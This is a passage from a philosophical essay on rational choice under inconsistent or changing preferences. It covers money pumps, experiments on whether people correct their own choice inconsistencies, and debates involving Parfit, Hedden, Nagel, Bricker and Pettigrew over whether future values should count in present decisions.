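Even if we allow people to be resolute, the holidaymaker still needs to decide which plan to stick to, and their preferences among the mountains, the coast and the city go round in a circle. Gustafsson discusses a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if the person prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. This rule excludes paying 1 for the mountains, because having the mountains for nothing is better and beats everything that the more expensive version beats. But all three destinations remain. A resolute holidaymaker can therefore avoid wasting money but has no basis for choosing where to go. If they settle on the mountains, they are in effect ignoring their preference for the city over them.

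### Which preference has to go?

To escape the pump, the holidaymaker needs to reverse only one of the three preferences, and any of them will do.

| Preference they reverse | Ranking that results |
|---|---|
| Mountains over coast | Coast, city, mountains |
| Coast over city | City, mountains, coast |
| City over mountains | Mountains, coast, city |

Each repair puts a different destination at the top, and all three protect the holidaymaker equally well. The money pump is therefore a reason to revise one of the preferences, but choosing which one takes further information. For example, if the holidaymaker would pay 200 for the mountains rather than the coast, 150 for the coast rather than the city, and only 5 for the city rather than the mountains, it would be sensible to give up the last preference. Or they might discover that they preferred the city to the mountains only because they had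 misread the price of the hotel.

Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend most of the conditions behind expected utility theory, including completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is close to a money pump. But all of these conditions concern the structure of a person's preferences, and very different sets of preferences can satisfy them.

### Relying on choices that never vary

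Perhaps the holidaymaker can leave the conflict unresolved and rely on whatever it doesn't affect. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule of this kind in 2009, mainly for judging whether a policy makes people better off. It ranks x above y only when the person never chooses y while x is available. Suppose we have seen the holidaymaker choose from each of these sets:

| Options available | Choice |
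|---|---|
| Mountains, coast | Mountains |
| Coast, city | Coast |
| Mountains, city | City |
| Mountains, coast, city | Mountains |
| Any one of the three, or a week at home | The trip |

They never stayed at home when they could have travelled, so all three trips rank above home. They never chose the coast when the mountains were available, so the mountains rank above the coast. The coast ranks above the city, because they chose the city only once, when the coast wasn't available. But the rule doesn't rank the mountains against the city, because they chose the city from the pair and the mountains from the set of three.

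Now suppose that they see the same three destinations on a rainy day and choose the city. Because the coast was also available, we can no longer rank the coast above the city. We can still rank the mountains above the coast and any trip above staying at home. These rankings are useful because they rule out two of the four options. Once we have seen a person choose from every pair, further choices can remove rankings but never add any.

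The rule can't produce a cycle. If it ranked the mountains above the coast, the coast above the city and the city above the mountains, someone offered all three could never choose one, but people who have to choose from three options do.

Because of this caution, the rule counts a single slip as much as a considered decision. If the holidaymaker once ticks "home" by accident, home no longer ranks below the trip they meant to book. The rule also doesn't rank two gambles if a person's choice between them varies from one trial to the next, or $100 and $110 a day later if the person plans to wait but then takes the $100. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed economists to set aside choices that people made under a misunderstanding, provided there is independent evidence of it, but someone then has to decide which choices were mistakes.

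### Correcting for error

A more ambitious proposal is to make that decision systematically. It treats people's choices as the product of a consistent set of preferences and various errors, such as inattention, bad arithmetic or weakness of will. Once economists identify and correct for the errors, the consistent preferences should remain. Critics call this preference purification. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) similarly assume that the choices people make after seeing their inconsistencies are closer to the preferences they would have if they deliberated fully and made no cognitive errors.

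The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that there may be no such set of preferences to find. In their view, purification assumes that every person contains an inner rational agent whose orderly preferences are distorted before they become choices. They discuss a well-known example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. He may know how both taste and how they affect his health. If he just feels like eating whatever he sees first, he hasn't reasoned badly, and better reasoning wouldn't give him a preference that stays the same however the counter is laid out.

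A defender of purification can make a weaker claim. As Benjamin and colleagues report, the philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can usefully attribute consistent preferences to people without supposing that these exist inside them. The preferences are then an account of what matters most to a person, which the person can accept or dispute. This answers the complaint about inner agents, but it also means the account is wrong if the customer says he has no general view about cake and fruit.

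Sugden's alternative is to value people's opportunities rather than try to find out what they truly prefer. If one cafeteria offers everything that another does and some extra dishes, it gives its customers at least as much opportunity, whatever they turn out to want. We can make this comparison without knowing whether their preferences are consistent. But we can't use it to compare a cafeteria that sells only cake with one that sells only fruit, because neither menu includes the other. Sugden's approach also seems better suited to the manager than to the customer. The manager can respond to inconsistent customers by stocking both dishes, but the customer still has to choose what to eat. Similarly, the approach may give the holidaymaker a good reason to buy a ticket they can exchange, but it doesn't help them choose which train to board.

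### Showing people their own inconsistencies

If inconsistent choices are mostly slips, people should want to correct them when they see them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University. They used six principles of choice, including transitivity and independence. The other four were:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks a gamble from a set of three also picks it over either of the others alone.
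- Dominance: if one gamble gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else in both shouldn't change the choice.
- Consistency: someone who chooses one gamble over another always does so.

Participants saw each principle as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for gambles they knew little about. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. They then chose between actual gambles, which the researchers had selected because people often break the principles when choosing between them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

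Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each rule, and 60% accepted all six. But accepting a rule didn't make people better at following it. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the 468 conflicts, people resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and only 13% by dropping the rule. They left 37% unresolved, and fatigue may explain some of these. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

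People might also have changed their choices because they thought the researchers wanted them to be consistent, or because they didn't want to look foolish. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. About 11% of participants accepted these opposite rules, and they too saw where their choices conflicted with them. The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite.

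| Rule that people had accepted and then broken | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six principles, in the laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, in the laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in a fifth of conflicts, so they had some tendency to obey any rule. They changed their choices more than twice as often to fit the sensible rules, which suggests that obedience wasn't the only reason. But online, people treated independence and its opposite almost identically, so their revisions are no evidence that they regarded breaking independence as a mistake. Online participants may have paid less attention. But those with below-average scores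 on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the reverse.

The results for transitivity are more convincing. People resolved 66% of the 41 violations by changing their choices, and dropped the rule in only 5%. When the rule was the opposite of transitivity, they never changed their choices to fit it, and dropped it in half of the 22 conflicts. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most people who accept transitivity and make cyclic choices would rather change those choices than drop the rule.

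### Mistakes or intentions?

Two follow-ups from 2026 qualify these findings. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the principles, but found that they saw violations as mistakes only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They suggest that the other principles may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. The new experiment focused on irrelevant alternatives, so the result for transitivity presumably depends on the original 41 violations.

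Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the absurd rules, which they suspected had made the sensible ones look better. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let everyone revise, including people who had rejected a rule from the start. Among 237 participants in Bonn, average acceptance fell to 61%, with 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity and 40% for branch independence.

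They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the principle and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the principle and still breaking it. Of the violations that clearly fit one group, about 70% were intentional. For transitivity, 73% were intentional, but this dropped to 43% among people who had accepted the principle at the start, the group Nielsen and Rehbeck had looked at. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from which people they counted.

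"Intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. People who decline a choice assistant may like making their own choices, and if they then leave a cycle uncorrected, they may be tired, since sessions took 90 minutes on average. Herweg and colleagues considered fatigue and found that people had changed their minds about the principle in 29% of intentional violations, so at least those people were paying attention, but the other violations are harder to interpret.

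They also give an example of why someone might defend a cycle. One of three events will happen, and each gamble pays a different amount depending on which:

| Chance of the event | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €24 | €14 | €9 |
| 30% | €5 | €14 | €9 |
| 30% | €5 | €3 | €9 |

Someone who dreads regret might choose gamble 2 over gamble 1, because they would hate to get €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose gamble 3 over gamble 2 to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. But they might choose gamble 1 over gamble 3, because getting €9 instead of €24 would be worse still. In an experiment that used pounds and halved the amounts, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices.

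These people could deny that they have made a mistake. They could reply that getting €5 and missing out on €14 is a different, worse outcome than getting €5 and missing out on €9. If so, gamble 1 differs between the two comparisons, and their preferences contain no cycle. Gustafsson considers a similar defence of the person who pays the trader, and objects that if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no series of choices would ever count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Whether these people have made a mistake then depends on whether it is rational to care about regret, and a gambler who thinks it is won't see anything to correct.

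### Finding a ranking or making one

Benjamin and colleagues gave people more time to reconsider. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, often presenting the same choice in several formats. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. When the answers formed a cycle, the student could rank the options or tick a box to decline. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the exercise.

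Among those 237, the share of possible cycles that actually occurred fell from 38.1% at the start of the first session to 5.3% at the end of the second. Other inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, with one exception. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had reached a decision by turning down a safe investment, and they did so about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%). This may be something they cared about rather than an error.

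The researchers tried to make inconsistency seem acceptable. Before the choices, they described a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes were circular, and 54% of the students said they could imagine feeling the same way. They also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to make people change their answers. But the screens for inconsistent pairs showed that the student had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another. Students could therefore see when to revise if they wanted to look consistent, so the comparison doesn't rule out pressure to do so.

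The second session gives a better test of whether students were uncovering a stable ranking beneath their mistakes or only tidying up their answers. Students who were only tidying up their answers could have done so differently in each session. If they were uncovering a stable ranking, their final answers in the two sessions should match much more closely than their initial ones. Agreement between the sessions rose only from 68.1% to 72.2%. Most students saw different sums of money in the two sessions, which could explain some of the mismatch, but even among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Benjamin and colleagues take the increase as evidence that people were moving towards the same preferences both times, but it is small compared with the fall in cycles. Some of the remaining differences could come from students who didn't much mind which option they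 got.

The students' own explanations are also mixed. When they revised inconsistent answers, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second explanation as a sign that deliberation helped people understand their preferences better. Taken literally, it means that the students formed new preferences during the experiment, so their earlier choices may have matched what they wanted at the time.

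## Should only present values count?

In the discussion under *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, another user answered the student with a thought experiment. Suppose someone tells you that they will break into your house tonight and rewire your brain so that, from tomorrow, you want to commit mass murder. Surely you would warn people so that they could stop you, rather than treat this like any other foreseen change in your desires and buy knives today while you still look sane.

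The commenter's explanation was that people act on what they care about now. You may well care about satisfying your later desires, but you almost certainly care more about people not getting stabbed. We can set out the general argument in three steps:

1. Whatever affects a person's decision must do so through something they care about when they decide.
2. A future desire can therefore affect the decision only if the person now cares about satisfying it.
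3. So a future desire counts only as one of the things the person cares about now, and only as much as they care about it.

This structural argument doesn't favour selfish or short-sighted people. The commenter would help future people who wanted only to paint eggs, though with some disappointment, but not those who wanted to torture the innocent. The student thought it reasonable for choices to depend on present values, but pointed out that these values might put the satisfaction of enough other people above anything the student personally wanted.

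The student also saw a weakness in the test case. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, so we would reject the knives even if we believed that future desires mattered in their own right. A better test uses a change that harms no one else, and the student might well prepare for a change like that. If the intruder is going to make you lose interest in football and love birdwatching, it seems sensible to buy binoculars and let your season ticket lapse. But the commenter also imagined a man who longs to climb Everest and learns that he will be rewired to enjoy lying on a sofa. He might care about his future happiness and still care more about Everest, so buying a better sofa isn't obviously the right response.

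### Deciding and having a reason

The first step of the argument is close to trivial. I decide with my present attitudes because I have no others to decide with. The conclusion, that only my present attitudes give me reasons, is much stronger. The two claims are easy to confuse because "counts" can mean "influences the decision" or "ought to influence it".

An executor might dislike the charity that a dead woman named in her will. The executor has to use their own judgement to settle the estate, and if they don't care about her wishes, those wishes won't motivate them. But they may still have a reason to carry out the will.

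The conclusion also depends on the premise that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves what they already care about. The commenter seems to accept this, and doubted that anyone could argue a person into caring about others if that person fundamentally didn't. Many followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume accept it too. But someone who thinks future values matter in their own right will reject it, and the rewiring case gives them no reason to change their mind.

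### Present aims and self-interest

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gave the fullest account of the present-aim view, on which a person's reasons for action come from what they want or value when they act. He distinguished three versions:

- Instrumental: people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires.
- Deliberative: people have most reason to do what would best achieve what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences.
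- Critical: some desires are irrational and don't directly give reasons. Rationality may also require certain desires, and then a person has a reason to act on them even if they don't have them.

"Desire" here includes intentions and projects, but not desires for something only as a means to something else. For example, someone who wants to join a library only to meet a librarian no longer has a reason to join once a friend has introduced them.

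Parfit's main target was the self-interest theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would be best for them over their whole lives. On one account of what makes a life good, a life goes better the more it fulfils the desires a person has at any time during it. If that account is right, the self-interest theory often conflicts with the present-aim view when a person's strongest desires change.

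On the present-aim view, what people now want for their future counts, so the view differs from living in the moment, though the two are easy to confuse. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for ever in one minute. Pressing a button would end it at once, but it would return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about their present state of mind should press the button. On the present-aim view, most people should not press it, because they now want very much to avoid fifty years of agony.

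Parfit argues against the self-interest theory with the example of a person who, knowing the facts and thinking clearly, chooses a painful death to save several other people. If this person had refused, they would have had a life worth living and felt no remorse. The choice is worse for them, but Parfit thinks it is rational. He thinks it can also be rational for an artist to care more about producing a masterpiece than about having a good life. These are strong examples against putting one's own good above everything else, but we can accept both and still think the artist should consider what she will care about at seventy.

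### Whose aims, and when?

Another of Parfit's arguments bears on future values. He describes self-interest theorists as treating differences between people as supremely important and differences between times in one person's life as unimportant. He argues that they can't defend this combination against opponents on both sides.

If a moralist asks a self-interest theorist why they won't help a stranger in pain, the theorist may reply that the pain gives the stranger a reason to act but gives the theorist none. A defender of the present-aim view can similarly say that next year's desire will give me a reason next year but gives me none today. If the theorist answers that a mere difference in time can't matter, the moralist can reply that a mere difference between people can't matter either.

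| View | Do reasons depend on whose aims they are? | Do they depend on when the person has the aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim view | Yes | Yes |

Parfit therefore calls the self-interest theory incompletely relative. It makes reasons relative to the person acting but not to the time of the action.

One reply is that people benefit from their own sacrifices but not from those they make for strangers. If I go to the dentist today, I am the one who has less toothache next month. Parfit responds that our connections to our later selves, such as memory, character and intentions, can weaken over time. I may have little in common with my self forty years from now. This response is most persuasive when values have changed a great deal, since the change itself weakens the connection.

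But even if Parfit is right that the self-interest theory is unstable, a person could abandon it for impartial morality instead of the present-aim view, and would then have to consider everyone's future desires. Parfit himself draws the limited conclusion that, at the least, if it is rational to follow the self-interest theory, it is also rational to follow one's present aims. He says little about whether the present-aim view can be defended against morality.

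### Rationality at a single moment

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, denies that people have any special rational duty to agree with themselves at other times. He imagines Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, mid-morning, lunch and tea, without any new evidence. He compares Frank with a conference hall full of physicists who hold different interpretations. Only Frank seems irrational, which suggests that we have to be consistent with ourselves in a way we don't with others. Hedden thinks the difference is that the physicists have different evidence from one another, while Frank has the same evidence all day.

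A time slice is a person at one moment. Hedden's view consists of two claims about it:

- Synchronicity: the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times.
- Impartiality: when you work out what attitudes to have, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden supports both with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. But we can work out what the copy in Los Angeles should believe just from the evidence she has. Hedden also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

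That article covers only belief. James Lenman reports in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden's later book applies Synchronicity to all requirements of rationality. Sarah Moss, who pressed Pettigrew on whether present utilities already cover future values, defends a similar view that includes action. She holds that what it is rational for you to do at a time depends entirely on your mental states at that time.

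This does not prove that only present values count. A person's present mental state includes beliefs about what they will value later, so a rule that tells people to give weight to the desires they now expect to have is compatible with Synchronicity. Impartiality is a bigger threat to prudence, because it rules out a special duty to one's own future self. Under Impartiality, Aneri should treat the strong preferences of the police officer she might become much as she would treat another person's. How far they should affect her choice depends on how much other people's preferences matter.

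Critics have found rules that seem to span time. Abelard Podgorski objected in 2016 that reasoning is a process and needs rules that apply to the whole process. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden allows that there may be such rules, but argues that they would derive from more basic rules about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a rule that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to spend August in Peru must eventually choose a flight. If the critics are right, people's earlier decisions and reasoning can constrain them, but this doesn't show that their future values do.

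### Nagel's timeless reasons

Defenders of temporal neutrality think rational people give equal consideration to all parts of their lives. In *Should We Delay Gratification?*, Dale Dorsey traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. He believes it himself but finds it especially hard to argue for.

Suppose you will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Thomas Nagel argues in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that you already have a reason to start learning it, even if you don't feel like it. Recognising this reason may make you want to learn, but the reason was there before the desire. Nagel can therefore accept that every decision involves a present desire while denying that every reason depends on one. If he is right, the conclusion of the structural argument does not follow from its first step.

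Nagel thinks reasons are timeless in the sense that if there will be a reason for something to happen, a person has a reason to promote it at any earlier time when they can. In his view, someone who denied this would be failing to see the present as just one time among others in their life, all equally real.

Nagel doesn't have to recommend buying knives before the rewiring, because his principle concerns the reasons you will have, and he can deny that wanting to commit murder will give you a reason to do it. It is harder to deny that Aneri's later love of conformity would give her a reason to be a police officer. If it would, then under Nagel's principle she has some reason now to become one. But her present values give her a reason to choose conservation work, and the principle doesn't determine which reason is stronger.

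Nagel also thinks we should see ourselves as one person among others, just as we should see the present as one time among others. As Parfit puts it, people who take this approach treat prudence as a local branch of rational benevolence. So a self-interest theorist who uses Nagel's argument about time will find it hard to reject his argument about other people.

### Bricker's prudent life

Phillip Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, worked out what it would mean to serve all of a person's values at once. For him, a prudent person makes the most of their life by the standards they hold over the whole of it. At each moment of a possible life, the person would assign that life some utility. Bricker takes the average:

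timeless utility of life L = (1 ÷ length of L) × Σ U at time t (L), summed over every time t in L

The most prudent life is the one with the highest timeless utility. The formula measures each life by the values the person would hold while living it. It therefore requires a common scale for values at different times and in different possible lives, and Bricker simply assumes that one exists.

He uses an average because a total can give the wrong result. For example, a man with incurable cancer might be able to live to 51, but only by going through a final year of severe decline that he has always thought not worth having. At every age, he rates a life of 50 years at 101 and one of 51 years at 100. Adding up his ratings for every year he lives gives the longer life 5,100 and the shorter one 5,050, although he has never preferred the longer life. The average correctly favours the shorter one.

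Bricker argues that we shouldn't judge a life just by whether the person who has lived it prefers it to the alternatives. He imagines a pill that would make someone a miserable slave and also make them prefer whatever actually happens to whatever could have happened. The slave's life would pass this test even though the person would find it wretched. Bricker's own formula avoids this result because it would give the slave's life a negative score and an ordinary life a positive one.

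Bricker also considers a philosopher whose only job offer is in rural Wyoming, and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He now hates the idea of living in the country, but if he went, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied than he would ever be in New York. Bricker thinks it would be prudent for him to go. By the same reasoning, Aneri should join the police, provided her later satisfaction is great enough to raise her lifetime average.

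The formula has a more awkward consequence for a complacency pill, which would leave a person completely satisfied with their life whatever happened. Bricker doubts that anyone who took it would survive as the same person, and says that a sharp enough break in preferences amounts to death. But he also suspects that personal identity comes in degrees. If so, a smaller change would count as partial survival, and he leaves open how to include that in the calculation.

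Bricker also says that he is not asking whether it is rational to be prudent. The philosopher could agree that moving to Wyoming would be prudent and still ask why he should serve the values of a man who likes rodeos. Bricker describes an alternative to following one's present values but doesn't argue that people ought to choose it.

### Ignoring desires one can foresee

Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. Suppose he pays anyway, because he loves rides today and doesn't care what he will want at ninety. He seems to be making a mistake, and temporal neutrality gives an obvious explanation, which is that he is ignoring the wishes of the person who will go on the trip.

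A defender of present aims can explain the mistake differently, using Bricker's idea of a desire that is conditional on its own persistence. For example, a diner who wants dessert after a large meal usually wants it only if they will still feel like eating it. If Erik wants to go on rides only when he will enjoy them, his present desires already count against the offer. He has then misunderstood what he wants, and we can explain his mistake without giving his later desires any independent weight.

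But some desires don't depend on the person continuing to hold them. Bricker describes a man who spends his life writing a masterpiece that will bring him fame after his death, but stops caring about fame just as he finishes it. If asked in his youth whether his changed self should decide about publication, he would have said no. Parfit's Russian nobleman, who expects to lose his youthful ideals, also has present desires of this kind.

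Erik might understand his desires perfectly well and still not care about being miserable at ninety. Parfit describes an extreme version of this attitude. A man cares normally about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain next Wednesday, though he knows how bad it will be and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Most people would call this preference irrational, but the instrumental version of the present-aim view implies that it gives him a reason to choose the agony.

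A follower of Hume could accept that result and say that the man is strange but not irrational. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes preferences that conflict with each other, such as cycles, from preferences that a person has no good reason to hold. Preferring pain on one day of the week to pain on another doesn't have to involve a conflict. Parfit objects that such a man cares about when the pain happens and not what it is like. But Podgorski points out that people care more about their own child's pain than a stranger's, and that isn't because of what the pain is like either. We can still object that the day of the week is no reason for a preference, but a follower of Hume can reply that our basic preferences don't need reasons.

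A defender of the deliberative version might predict that the man would care about Tuesdays if he thought clearly enough. This may be true of most people, but it is a guess about psychology. Parfit objects that if a desire is irrational, a complete theory should include that fact rather than rely on the hope that no clear-thinking person will have it.

His own critical version does include it, and someone who accepts that version can also claim that rationality requires people to care about the desires they expect to have. This would explain Erik's mistake. But if Erik has a reason to consider his later wishes even though he doesn't care about them now, those wishes matter independently of his present concerns. This version of the present-aim theory therefore no longer supports the conclusion of the structural argument.

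Examples about pain may also make future values look more important than they are. Agony on Tuesday will be bad for the man who ignores Tuesdays, whatever he thinks about it today. A pacifist who expects to become a militarist isn't overlooking a similar harm. She knows what she will value and thinks she will be wrong. Our reaction to the man is a good reason to take future suffering into account, but only a weak reason to defer to future convictions.

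### Are future values already included?

A constructivist, who treats utilities as a summary of preferences, might think that there is nothing left to settle, because a person's present utilities already include whatever weight their future values deserve. To test this claim, suppose that a person's utility for a possible life is

(1 − w) × its value by their present standards + w × its value by the standards they would have in that life

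where w is the weight they give to the later standards. Someone with a w of 0 considers only their present values, and someone with a w of 1 defers completely to their later ones. Whatever w is, the formula gives each life a single number, and a person who ranks gambles by the expected value of these numbers meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. On a common scale, Aneri should join the police if her w is above about 0.29, and take the conservation job if it is lower. From enough of her choices, we might be able to work out which w she uses, but we couldn't learn from them which one she ought to use. Her present utilities contain the weight she gives to her future values, which may not be the weight they deserve.

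As a realist, Pettigrew separates Aneri's local utilities from the utility she should decide with, so he can ask which weight she ought to use. But someone who thinks only present values count can accept that these local utilities will change and still say she should use today's.

Pettigrew rejects that answer, arguing that people need to be able to escape their current values or they risk becoming parochial. This will appeal to people who already value being open to change. Someone content with their present values may not see it as a reason, unless Pettigrew can show that avoiding parochialism matters whether or not they care about it.

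Pettigrew's approach also risks counting the same concern twice. Aneri's present rating of 3 for police work may already reflect some concern for how satisfied she would be as an officer. If she also counts her later rating of 10, her future satisfaction enters the calculation through both numbers. To avoid this, he needs a measure of Aneri's present wants that excludes her wish to be content later. But being content later is one of the main things many people want from a career.

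## Should a person choose what their future self will value?

Someone who wants lemon sorbet on Mondays but chocolate on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, so sometimes a person should choose what their future self will value. Pettigrew remembers telling his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The reply is funny because he judges future meals by his present taste, even though his taste would have changed by the time he ate them.

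The unchanging-utility account explains both cases by a constant desire for pleasure. Stigler and Becker explained in a similar way why people who listen to a lot of good music usually come to want more of it. On their account, the listener's tastes stay the same, but listening builds a kind of skill, so each further hour produces more of the appreciation the listener always wanted.

Suppose each flavour gives 8 units of pleasure on its good day and 5 on its bad day. Lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday then score 16 together, while the same two tubs in the opposite order score 10. For deeper changes, the account replaces pleasure with getting what one prefers, so the general rule is:

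value of a life = Σ (how well events at time t satisfy the values held at t), summed over every t

Under this rule, a person rates only what is happening to them at each moment, whereas Bricker's formula uses their ratings of their whole life. This difference matters for people with long projects.

### Wanting something only until it arrives

Pettigrew's example is Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will strongly want to have written a book, but she won't value the writing itself, and she sees little value in half-finished novels. From talking to other writers, she expects the desire to fade once the book is done. So she will never have a finished book while she wants one, and under the rule, writing the novel counts for nothing. Pettigrew thinks it would still be rational to write it, because she would spend every day working towards what she then values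 most.

*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* treats cases like this, in which the desire and its object exist at different times, as unclear for theories that link a person's well-being at a given time to their desires. One solution is to return to whole-life ratings. Throughout her years of writing, Chinara would rate a life with a finished novel above one without, and those ratings could outweigh her later indifference. Pettigrew does not object to this version, which he regards as a special case of his own proposal to average a person's values over time.

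### Satisfaction made to order

The rule also gives people a reason to acquire desires just because they will be easy to satisfy. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, uses an addictive drug to test the view that fulfilling desires makes a life better. In his example, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection of the drug, and you have a lifetime's supply. Neither the injection nor its after-effects are pleasant, and the desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour. If every strong desire fulfilled makes a life go better, the drug greatly improves yours, but Parfit expects almost everyone to disagree that it does.

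He responds by counting only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. The addict gets what they want each morning but may well prefer a life without the addiction, in which case the drug has made their life worse. This response works as long as the drug doesn't change the addict's global desires. A stronger drug could make the addict love being an addict. Bricker's complacency pill would do the same, because it makes people satisfied with whatever life they have.

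Aneri's police job is a milder version of such a pill. Suppose she works for 30 years and her values change after the first year. The police job scores 3 for that year and 10 for each of the other 29, a total of 293, against 150 for conservation work. Even if she came to rate police work at only 5.2, it would still win by 153.8 to 150. A slightly better fit would be enough, however far the job moved her from what she now cares about. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you were willing to change your values radically whenever that would get you more of what you then wanted.

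*Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* follows this reasoning to its limit. The student who wrote it would rather give a piece of cake to someone who likes cake than to someone who doesn't, and to someone with time to finish it than to someone who has to leave after two bites. It then seemed consistent to change a person who dislikes cake into someone who likes it, and serve them a slice. And if all that matters is a match between what people value and what happens, it may be easier to change the people than the world. The student concluded that the best plan would be to alter everyone so that they valued most whatever was going to happen, but added that this felt wrong.

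The first two choices concern where a cake will do most good, given what people already like. In the third, nobody has an unmet wish until the student creates one. We could reject this step by denying that a satisfied desire is a gain. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that what matters is avoiding frustrated desires, so creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off. On this view, there is no reason to take Parfit's drug or to convert people to cake. But there is still a reason to change the desires of anyone who is going to be disappointed, so the view still supports much of the student's plan. It also implies that taking a pill that removed all of a person's desires would be better than living any life that contained a single disappointment.

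The commenter who had imagined the murderous rewiring gave a simpler answer. They preferred a world of people doing adventurous things, even if those people satisfied fewer of their preferences than people wired to be content. This is a present preference about what future people should want. The rule can't take it into account because it measures only whether people get what they want, whatever that is.

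### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe what he called adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously playing down whatever they can't have. He asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options had shaped those wants. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum had a similar concern about women who say they are content with little food or schooling because they have never been able to expect more.

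Elster distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. Aneri fits neither description exactly. The conservation job is within her reach, and she can see the change coming, but she wouldn't be training herself on purpose. Still, as with the fox, her satisfaction would be poor evidence that she had chosen well, because she would probably have become satisfied with police work whether or not it was the better career.

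The claim that adapted preferences are mistaken or shouldn't count needs a further argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 to treating a deaf person's preference for their own life as sour grapes. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, agrees that the preference isn't misguided, because deafness may have shaped the person's character and friendships, and it is reasonable to value the life and self one has. But she denies that this shows deafness to be as good as hearing. She thinks it is considerably worse, which many deaf people dispute. Her more general claim, which doesn't depend on that judgement, is that people can reasonably be glad of something they had no good reason to choose.

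### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what one did to the alternative, not necessarily feeling happy. The reasoning seems sound, and people use it for much larger decisions.

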